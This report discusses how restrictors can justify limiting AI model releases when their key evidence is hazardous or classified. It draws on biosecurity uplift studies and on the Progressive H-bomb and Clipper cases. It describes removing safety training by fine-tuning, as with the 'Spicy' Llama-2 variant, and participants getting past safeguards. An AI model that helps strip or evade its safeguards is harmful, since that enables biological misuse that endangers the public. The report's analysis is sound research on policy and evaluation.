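# Classified and hazardous evidence in the case for restricting AI model releases

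## Why do people who want to restrict a model have to ask for trust?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Testers check, for example, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or guide an untrained person through laboratory work that would help in making a biological weapon. A developer that dislikes the results may hold its model back. An official may order a limit. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. An outside researcher may argue that somebody ought to step in. In this report, a "restrictor" is anyone who argues for or imposes a limit on a model's release.

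The best evidence for restricting an AI model may be a working description of how to do damage with it. Publishing that description would spread the danger, so people who want the restriction have to ask the public to accept their conclusion on trust if they withhold it. Most people who argue from evidence do not have this problem. A medicines regulator that withdraws a drug, for example, can usually publish the trial that alarmed it without harming readers.

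### What there is to restrict

Training a model mainly produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. With closed weights, the developer keeps them on its own servers and users send their questions there. The developer can block some requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and that users can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, with minimal cost and effort.

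Staged release is an option between full release and no release. A developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access in steps, pausing if trouble appears. The last step matters most when it is publishing the weights, because no one can reverse that.

How much a restriction achieves depends on what attackers could do without the model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the ordinary meaning of "uplift" as the help a model provides beyond what the user already knows. Marginal uplift is a stricter measure that counts only the help beyond what the same person could get from the internet, experts and already available models. A model may provide a great deal of information about dangerous chemistry and still have a marginal uplift near zero, if an older model that anyone can download provides the same information.

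The burden of proof also matters. This rule settles which side must produce evidence before a release is restricted and how strong that evidence must be, so it can decide a case before anyone looks at the facts. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks, which puts the burden on whoever wants to release. The US government leaned toward putting it on those who want restrictions in 2024, when it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

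### An invented case

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its new model would help beginners make a pathogen. It recruits 90 volunteers with no laboratory training and divides them at random into three groups of 30. One group has the internet, another has the internet and the best model already on the market, and the third has the internet and the new model. Beginners usually fail at one step in making the pathogen, so the laboratory has all 90 volunteers attempt a procedure that requires the same technique but uses a harmless bacterium.

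In the internet group two people succeed. Four succeed with the older model and 15 with the new one. Measured against the internet alone, the new model has added 13 successes in 30, or about 43 percentage points. Measured against the older model it has added 11, or about 37 points, and this smaller figure is the marginal uplift, since a ban on the new model would leave attackers with the older one. (The numbers are made up. Had the older model produced 14 successes, the same 15 would have meant almost nothing.)

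The design is realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes human uplift studies as comparisons between people with a model and people with existing tools, often in a randomised trial. The harmless bacterium is realistic too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who test real weapons work, or publish the results, risk breaking national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often use similar but harmless tasks instead.

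The laboratory now has to decide what to publish. A full paper would name the hard step, explain why the bacterium is a fair substitute for the pathogen, reproduce the model's most useful answers and identify the model. A competent reader could then judge whether the finding holds up, but an attacker would also learn which step is hard, which model gets a beginner past it, and perhaps how to phrase the questions.

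The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk arising from the spread of *true* information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (*Information Hazards*, 2011). The model's answers are the clearest example because they contain instructions. But even public information can be hazardous. Bostrom observes that an adversary has a vast number of possible routes to search, so drawing attention to a promising one raises the risk, even if every fact about it is already in print. Simply naming the step and the model could draw that attention.

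A laboratory might say only that its model gives dangerous help to beginners and that it will not release the model. Readers then cannot tell whether the laboratory tested 90 people or nine, whether it compared the model with anything, or whether the volunteers did something that matters for making a pathogen. They have to rely on the word of a company with interests of its own. Withholding the details can also reveal a little. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

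*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of whether language models help novices with computer-based biology tasks, reports aggregate results but leaves out operational detail. Its impact statement argues that concealing the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk. If the invented laboratory did the same, it could publish the group sizes, the random assignment and the counts of two, four and 15. This would be much better than an assertion, because readers could check the arithmetic and see the comparison with the older model.

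Readers could not check the bacterium. The 15 successes are alarming if the harmless procedure resembles the hard step and irrelevant if it doesn't, but nobody can argue that point in public without naming the step. Even a careful summary therefore leaves readers trusting the laboratory on the most important question.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Undisclosed evidence is the broadest term for what the laboratory holds back. It covers any evidence that someone cites for a decision but does not show to the public, for whatever reason. Classified evidence is the narrower category that a government protects by law and shows only to people with security clearance, and anyone who leaks it may face prosecution. A company's private test results are undisclosed but not classified, and confusing the two makes the company's confidentiality seem official when it isn't.

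Readers of a redacted report can usually see that something was removed, but they have to guess whether it mattered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for reports by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

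Such an evaluator is one kind of trusted reviewer, a person or body that may see undisclosed evidence and tell the public whether it supports the stated conclusion. A trusted reviewer can disagree with that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, non-public material for a review of part of its February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

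Two government bodies come up repeatedly in this role. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The department called it the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reflects. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

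### Three reasons for withholding

"We cannot publish this" can mean different things, and people on both sides of these disputes tend to confuse them. Asking who would gain if the evidence were published helps separate them.

Sometimes the content is hazardous, and an attacker would gain from seeing it. The invented laboratory's hard step is an example, as are the model's answers. Of the three reasons, only this one depends on what a stranger could do with the information. It also applies to some parts of a document far more than to others, since an attacker would gain nothing from knowing the number of volunteers.

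Sometimes disclosure would help the target of spying by exposing intelligence sources or methods. Suppose the laboratory ran its study because an intelligence agency had warned that a particular group was asking AI models about the hard step. Publishing the warning would not give away a recipe, but it would tell the group that somebody is reading its messages, and the agency would lose its access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on state actors' use of AI. A similar but smaller problem arises outside intelligence work. Scale AI, a company that built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI, withholds the data even though publishing it would not help anyone make a weapon. According to FedScoop, it does so because models learn widely distributed tests, and their scores then mean little.

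Disclosure can also be commercially or politically inconvenient. Rivals, journalists, litigants or voters would gain from it, and the company or the official would lose. Secrecy for this reason need not involve bad faith. Bostrom lists the loss of intellectual property to a competitor as a hazard in its own right, and a firm can have a good claim to its trade secrets, but that is a different kind of claim from "people could die if we print this". Less respectable reasons for secrecy include hiding that a laboratory's study had only nine volunteers, or that a minister announced a ban before reading the evidence.

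Hiding evidence because it is inconvenient can also favour release. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. In both cases the hidden evidence supported a restriction. A laboratory that wants to sell its model has the same motive to hide an alarming result as someone who wants to restrict the model has to hide a weak one.

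One file may contain material of all three kinds, and sometimes there are two reasons to withhold a single item. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that details of a model's training data help outside evaluators infer which dangerous abilities it may have learned, but that disclosing them increases both security and intellectual property risks. Developers' own policies do little to separate these reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, quotes one that promises, in a single sentence, to publish information about its models with care to limit information hazards and to protect commercially sensitive information. The assessment calls for criteria, set in advance, for what the company may redact.

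Without criteria for withholding evidence, an outsider cannot tell why a paragraph was blacked out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards risks becoming "a cover for selective opacity" if nobody specifies who decides and by what criteria. It proposes that a committee sign each restriction and record it in a public log, with the category of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the restriction, while the material itself stays private.

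### Three positions on undisclosed evidence

Some people would trust the authority. They think certain officials, or in some cases the developer, have the expertise and access to all the evidence, so the public should accept their judgement as it accepts many other national security decisions. They may accept that the authority is sometimes wrong but think its mistakes do less harm than disclosure would, or than having no restriction at all. An executive order of June 2026 sets up something close to this for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it.

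Others accept that some evidence must stay unpublished, and would trust the restrictor if someone independent of it had read that evidence. The Federation of American Scientists takes this position on the June order, proposing that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. McCaslin and colleagues apply the same idea to developers, who would leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and print that party's statement in the report. People who agree on the principle can still disagree about how much the independent reviewer must see, and whether it may publish a dissent or only register one in private.

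The remaining position gives undisclosed evidence no weight in favour of a restriction. Its holders can accept that a secret finding may be true, but they think a restriction must be justified by evidence the public can examine. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, comes close to this view in asking for powerful systems to be verified against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable", though he does not call secret evidence worthless. The position matters most when a restrictor binds somebody else. The invented laboratory may shelve its own model for any reason, but if a government relied on the laboratory's unpublished study to stop a rival from releasing a similar model, holders of this position would say that the government had not yet made its case.

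## Which parts of the evidence are dangerous to publish?

How much these three positions differ in practice depends on how much of the evidence has to stay secret. If every page of a study would help an attacker, the public can only decide whether to trust the restrictor. If only a few pages are dangerous, the restrictor can publish the rest, and even someone who gives secret evidence no weight may find enough there to accept the restriction.

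An uplift study has roughly eight parts: the threat pathway (the steps an attacker would have to complete), the tasks participants attempted, elicitation (getting the best out of the model through prompts and sometimes further training), transcripts of the model's replies, the comparison group, the sample size, the scores and the conclusion. A sceptic mostly needs the design, the comparison group, the sample and the overall result. These are usually among the safest parts to publish, though the exceptions tend to be the serious cases.

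### Recipes, ideas and attention

Bostrom first sorts information hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard is the risk of pointing an adversary to a promising route that is already in print.

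People often use "attention hazard" for the risk that announcing a success will invite others to try. Bostrom classes most of that risk as an idea hazard because, he observes, merely showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will set out to copy it and succeed. Announcing that a particular model got beginners past a particular step creates both hazards, since it shows that the step can be passed and draws attention to one step and one tool. A laboratory can reduce the attention hazard by not naming the step, but it can't remove the idea hazard without withholding its conclusion.

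Research meant for defence can be especially dangerous to publish. Bostrom points out that the more effectively defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. This applies to uplift studies, because a good one focuses on a vulnerability by design.

He lists three more forms that matter less here. Template hazards arise when people imitate an example, and signalling hazards arise when an action reveals something about whoever performs it. Evocation hazards arise when vivid wording triggers states of mind that dry wording would not, which is a reason to report a model's worst answers in dry language.

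Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. His list includes the enemy hazard, where information makes an adversary stronger, but also embarrassment, disappointment and spoiled stories. So a company that calls a result an information hazard has not yet claimed that anyone could get hurt. Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. His categories help a laboratory describe what worries it about a page, but to decide whether to publish the page, it still has to ask how much an attacker would gain from it and how much a reader would lose without it.

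### An uplift study, part by part

The ratings below are judgements about a typical study of biological or chemical misuse, and a particular study can depart from them.

| Part of the study | What an attacker gains from it | What a reader gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat pathway | A lot if it ranks specific routes; little if it names only a broad type of attack | A lot: it explains why the tasks matter |
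| Task list | A lot if it shows which steps experts consider hard; little if the tasks are harmless and standard | A lot: it shows whether the tasks resemble the real thing |
| Prompts and elicitation method | A lot: working questions, and perhaps a way round the safeguards | Some: it shows whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Transcripts | Most of all: the instructions themselves | Some: they show whether the model or the participant did the work |
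| Comparison group | Almost nothing | A great deal: there is no uplift figure without one |
| Sample size and recruitment | Almost nothing | A great deal: they show how far chance could explain the result |
| Scores | Little if pooled; more if broken down by step or by model | A great deal |
| Conclusion | Little if general; more if it shows that something specific is possible | Little without the other parts |

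The comparison group and the sample size are the easy cases. Transcripts are fairly easy too, because a summary can often replace them.

It is hard to decide whether to publish the threat pathway and the task list, because both are very useful to attackers as well as readers. Redacting the names but leaving the structure of the task visible helps a little. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up test question that hides the pathogen and the modification but keeps the question's format and its place in the difficulty ranking. Readers can then tell what kind of question it is, but not whether it is a good one.

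### Judging a study with pages missing

An early example shows that readers can find a serious weakness in a study without seeing its dangerous pages. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, were asked to play a bioterrorist who openly states his intentions and wants to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

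The participants typed their questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. "Base" was the chat model that Meta had released. "Spicy" was a version that outside developers had retrained to ignore its safety training, and that the researchers had then trained further on virology papers. Base almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer, though it often mentioned the law or ethics first. Nobody gathered enough information in one to three hours to obtain the virus, but one person came very close. The researchers added that Spicy could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

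Before scoring the results, the researchers privately mapped several routes to the virus and wrote a checklist of the key information for each. The published figure shows the routes as chains of bubbles and marks which items participants found, but doesn't name them. The paper prints selected extracts from the models' replies but not the full chat logs, which readers with "legitimate interests" may request case by case.

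The researchers also chose the virus with safety in mind. They estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread, because most people today have some immunity to its descendants. They cite conversations with virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists for that figure, so readers cannot see the evidence for this reassurance either.

The main weakness, visible in the published paper, is that no group had only the internet. Comparing Base with Spicy shows what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, but not whether Spicy adds anything to a search engine, which participants could use throughout. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they were claiming only that models make the information quicker and easier to find and understand, not that it was unobtainable elsewhere. That is plausible, but without an internet-only group the study could not measure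 how much quicker and easier, and revealing the hidden bubbles in the figure would not change that.

The redactions prevent readers from telling whether the checklist covered the difficult parts of each route or only the parts that are easy to look up. Kevin Esvelt, the corresponding author, wrote the checklist and was one of the two people who tested whether the models could complete the routes. An outsider with access to the checklist could have checked its coverage.

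### Removing the danger before the experiment

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had far less to withhold in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* because they designed the study to avoid most of the danger. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals from those filters could not explain a poor result.

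Participants attempted five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its known genetic sequence. No task involved a pathogen, and the researchers made the tasks biologically unconnected so that the product of one was not the starting material for a dangerous next step. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). These counts are too small to show whether models helped or hindered. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

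Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Because so few people in either group did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and they call it underpowered.

Other results slightly favor the model group. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in a dish, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 procedural stages. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis pooling all the tasks, which put the typical improvement at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People on either side of the debate over restrictions could misuse this trial, but readers can catch the misuse by checking the published counts and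 intervals.

The researchers registered the design in advance and published their statistical plan and analysis code. In their statement on data and code, they do not offer the participants' conversations with the models. This omission probably does little damage, because readers would mainly want the conversations to judge whether people used the models properly, and the paper reports on that. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A sceptic can reasonably argue that better-trained users would have gained more. Hong and colleagues concede this and warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

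An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded, each had a representative on the board. This is a small reason to be cautious about the board's independence, but readers have to take much less on trust from this paper than from Gopal and colleagues.

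Designing the trial to be safe made it less realistic. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process, and the researchers simplified some tasks. So a critic can say that the trial was too artificial to reveal much about a real attack. But the critic can make that argument in public, task by task, because the paper names the general process and describes each stand-in. Nobody could do that with the invented laboratory's bacterium. Hong and colleagues could publish these details because the process they modelled has been in the scientific literature for years. A laboratory worried about a pathway that few people had thought of would have to hide the pathway itself, even if its trial used only harmless materials.

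The laboratory evidence remains thin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), still relied on this trial for its account of novices at the bench, and concluded that models help mainly with digital tasks. It also cited a later analysis, according to which people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge (hands-on skill that is hard to write down) and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Both findings can be true, since a beginner may be unable to follow accurate guidance. Researchers can report a trial's results as counts of successes, but readers who want to check a claim about accurate guidance may ask to see the guidance itself.

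### Tests whose questions stay private

Hong and colleagues chose models partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test with outside colleagues. According to Chan and colleagues, the best model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialisms.

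Few people can read those questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study that used the VCT to test novices, participants agreed not to share the questions, and the staff collecting the data could not see the answers. But the public does know that the test has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, and that guessing rarely works because a respondent must pick out every correct statement from a list. These details are enough to expose some misuses of a score. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new AI model's VCT result without the 172 questions that need images, and warns readers not to treat it as performance on the whole test. A reader who didn't know the test's length would miss that the score covers 107 of 279 questions.

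Readers who can't see the VCT's questions can't judge how closely they relate to making a weapon. That matters, but the most important doubt about the test so far is whether a high score means a model can help a novice in the laboratory, and readers can understand that doubt without the questions. Models that beat virologists on such questions gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Their trial was too small to settle the point.

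Tests are also kept private so that their scores stay meaningful. Some participants in the novice study found questions from two public tests posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those tests. As with Scale AI's chemistry test, this concern may be as strong a reason for the VCT's secrecy as any danger, because the VCT's developers left out explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has a similar format, but biosecurity experts selected its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. Publishing even its list of topics, without questions or answers, would create an attention hazard.

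### What novices achieved at a screen

In the novice study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had no science background and alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked under only one of these conditions. Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

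The published numbers let readers correct the paper's headline claim. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy was 17% with models and 5% without, a ratio of about three and a half. The interval that the paper attaches to 4.16 is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of successes per attempt, and that explains the gap. The effect is still large, but a press release that gave only the multiplier would have overstated it, and readers could not have noticed.

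Readers can also see some weaknesses in the published design. The ten participants without a science background were assigned alternating conditions instead of random ones, everyone knew which condition they were in, and only two people attempted each question on most of the tests. Models working alone often beat novices using the same models, which suggests that the novices didn't get the best answers the models could give. These details don't help an attacker, but they affect how much weight a government should give the result.

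### When the result is the hazard

Other findings from the novice study are harder to classify as safe. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. For a policymaker this may be the most important number in the paper, because it bears on whether a developer could release a model with safeguards instead of holding it back. For someone thinking about misuse, it is encouragement to persist. The figure contains no technique and nobody could follow it as an instruction, yet it shows where a barrier is weak. (It is also softer than it looks, since not mentioning a difficulty is different from not having one.)

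The problem is sharper when scores are broken down by task. The widest gap in the study was on one programming exercise, where people with models averaged 77.8% and people without them 16.7%. A specialist would want to know which exercise it was to judge whether the gap matters, and an attacker would want to know for the same reason. Pooling the scores, which gives 5% against 17%, removes most of the information that could guide an attacker but also some of what could persuade a specialist.

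The same study suggests that even a reference to a published paper can be dangerous. For a long virology exercise, the researchers gave every human participant the paper that described the relevant method. People without models scored 58.2% and people with models 53.4%, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. They suspect that the hard part was finding the paper, which they had already done for the participants. The evidence is weak because nobody tried the exercise without the paper, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. But if they are right, a single reference to public literature closed most of the gap between novices with frontier models and novices without them. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Even if an editor removed every secret from a report, its citations could still be the most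 useful part to someone who wanted to misuse it.

The study's impact statement acknowledges that the paper creates an attention hazard, because it shows that models can replace expertise that used to be a natural barrier. Leaving out operational detail addresses data hazards but does little about an attention hazard, which needs no detail. The case for publishing therefore rests on the need to warn biosecurity experts and governments early enough for them to design controls.

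The argument for publishing seems strong for the pooled result. By 2026 an attacker would have learned little from hearing that chatbots help novices with biology questions, but a government deciding on safeguards could use the size of the effect. The argument is weaker for task-by-task scores, because defenders could often get those details privately and lose nothing. The statement makes one case for the whole paper, without separating the pooled result from the task scores.

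How hazardous a result is also depends on its size and specificity. Gopal and colleagues' participants fell short of a complete plan, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, and the other two studies scored answers given at a computer. Researchers judged all four studies fit to publish. But suppose a laboratory found that nine in ten beginners, using a model that anyone could soon download, could complete a step that almost everyone had failed before. The laboratory would have very strong grounds for a restriction, but an attacker could learn from the score alone that the step was no longer an obstacle. The laboratory could still publish its sample size, comparison group and method of assignment, but it would have to think hard about whether to publish the success rate, which the public would most need to see.

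## How did earlier disputes over secret evidence end?

Long before the debate over AI models, the US government was asking people to accept conclusions drawn from material they could not read. Three of these disputes are well documented. They concerned a 1979 magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, a secret cipher in the 1990s, and two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012. In each case, a few insiders judged the material, and enough of it has since become public for outsiders to check their judgement.

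### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, asked the US Department of Energy to confirm the accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of it was "restricted data", a legal category covering all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. They offered to help rewrite the secret parts, but the magazine declined, and the government sued to stop publication.

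The government argued that even public facts could become secret once combined, because an author who pieces together scattered information can produce something dangerous that did not exist before. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find what Morland had found, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. They were arguing about what is now called marginal uplift.

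Very few people were in a position to settle the dispute in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* The judge, Warren (1979), worked from sworn statements by experts on both sides. He turned down a suggestion to appoint his own panel of experts because he thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He offered to send the dispute to five mediators with security clearance (two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair), who would review the proposed deletions and report in ten days. The parties did not agree, and in late March he issued an injunction against publishing the technical passages.

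Morland and his editors could not read the government's secret filings. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported in the Washington Post that only the defence lawyers and a few nuclear experts helping them had access on the defence side. Morland was still complaining about "secret evidence hidden from the defense" some twenty years later. *The United States vs. The Progressive* gave the magazine's readers excerpts from the sworn statements, including one from a government witness who admitted to having no scientific training.

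Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of gifted scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one, and he found that it contained vital concepts that were not public. One statement that impressed him came from the eminent physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew those concepts.

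Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would damage press freedom, but that damage could be repaired later. If he wrongly allowed publication, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk". The argument is serious because some errors are permanent. But it depends much more on the size of the disaster than on its likelihood, so nearly anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe can use it. The only check on it was Warren's factual finding that the article added something a foreign weapons team could not easily get elsewhere, and outsiders could not examine that finding.

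Ray Kidder, another physicist with clearance and a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, thought it was wrong. He wrote to Bethe a week after the injunction, and the two exchanged ten letters. Morland (2002) published them in *The 1979 Bethe – Kidder Correspondence* after the government declassified the secret ones.

Kidder drew Bethe's attention to eight documents. One was a 1977 letter in which Livermore's classification officer told the Department of Energy that German fusion researchers already understood one of the article's central ideas, and asked what the policy on classifying that idea should now be. The letter was itself secret and had to reach Bethe separately. He called it relevant, but compared it to a slow leak and the article to a blow-out. The department's own files held evidence that weakened its case, and the secrecy rules that protected bomb designs kept that evidence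 from the public until 2001.

Kidder and Bethe soon agreed on the source of their disagreement. Kidder assumed that a government serious about hydrogen bombs would set up a competent team, which would search the fusion literature and find the answer by comparing the published articles. Bethe was thinking of countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to get the idea by themselves, and he doubted that creative scientists read very much. The letters that identified this difference were unclassified and sent by ordinary post, so the most important question in the dispute, how capable an attacker to assume, could have been debated publicly.

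AI uplift studies also raise the question of which kind of attacker a finding is about. Gopal and colleagues studied beginners and people who already knew some biology, while Hong and colleagues studied novices. Neither study's participants resemble a well-funded laboratory. Someone arguing for restriction can say publicly which kind of attacker a secret finding is about without revealing the finding itself.

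Kidder believed that Bethe conceded in the end. In the last letter, an undated note, Bethe maintained his view of the French weapons programme but wrote that on two of the published exhibits "you are right". He was answering Kidder's narrow points that an encyclopaedia's diagrams showed something the classification guide treated as secret, and that a magazine article directed readers to a Soviet paper. Bethe may have accepted both corrections without accepting that the secret was out. Morland, who published the letters along with Kidder's reading of them, had an obvious interest in that reading.

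The case ended before an appeals court could decide it. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, had written an 18-page letter setting out the key principles of the bomb. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, a court order barred a Berkeley publication from printing the letter. The Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed it in September, and the government dropped its suit the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal on 1 October with a one-word dismissal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the magazine published Morland's article in November.

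Making the case in secret had created a new danger. Government lawyers told the court that some of their own secret filings were more sensitive than the article. Babcock and O'Toole reported that officials thought parts of Hansen's letter resembled those filings and suspected a leak, while the defence lawyers denied breaking the court's order. Even if nothing leaked, the government had put more sensitive information in writing and given it to more people in order to prove that the article was dangerous.

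The government's claim that the material was secret fared badly, since the government acknowledged that many of the same secrets had come out earlier through accidental declassification. Part of the record is now open because DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, who wrote *Born Secret* (1981), gave the University of Chicago Libraries a complete set of the unclassified papers from the closed proceedings. The government's forecast of harm is much harder to judge, because a country that learned something useful from Morland's article would be unlikely to announce it.

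Kidder also complained that the lawsuit had advertised the secret. Government experts had confirmed in unclassified statements that Morland was broadly right, and the world had learned that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics could work out the secret. In Bostrom's terms, the lawsuit had created an attention hazard. Bethe agreed that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look, but asked whether the government should therefore let anyone print a major military secret. Kidder said it should not, if it could show that the information was both major and secret. An official who publicly restricts an AI model because of its biology skills faces the same difficulty.

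Morland's case differs from AI because his article was itself the dangerous thing. Once a newspaper had printed similar material, an injunction could no longer keep the information secret. A closed AI model is separate from the evidence about it. If somebody leaked the transcripts from the invented laboratory's study, attackers would get some instructions but not the model, and the restriction would remain mostly effective until a rival released something equivalent. The court in Morland's case had little to go on except sworn opinion, because nobody outside a few governments could test a hydrogen bomb design. But outsiders can run experiments on any AI model already on sale, as Hong and colleagues did, so someone who wants to restrict such a model has less excuse for offering only opinions.

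### The secret cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an encryption system for sensitive but unclassified communications. The system was meant to protect people from eavesdroppers while letting the police listen when the law allowed. Usually called Clipper, after its chip, it relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key.

Each device had its own permanent key, and two escrow agents each held half of it. At the start of a call, the device sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field. This contained the device's identification number and a copy of the call's temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. Police who intercepted the call could read the number, get the two halves from the agents, rebuild the permanent key and use it to decrypt the temporary one.

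The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed Skipjack, the cipher that scrambled the conversation, and classified it as secret. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review*, gave two reasons for the secrecy. Anyone who knew the design could build a compatible device that left out the police access, and the design would also reveal techniques that the NSA used in ciphers for classified information. They concluded that publishing the design would not have exposed anyone's messages, because the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy.

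Users had to trust that the NSA had not built in a weakness. To reassure them, the government invited 11 outside experts to inspect the cipher, provided that they got security clearance and reported publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The other five, Brickell, Denning and their three colleagues, first met in June 1993 and published their report about five weeks later.

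They examined two ways of breaking the cipher. In a brute-force attack, an adversary tries every possible key. The existing government standard, DES, had 56-bit keys and Skipjack had 80-bit keys, so Skipjack had 2<sup>24</sup> (nearly 17 million) times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993.

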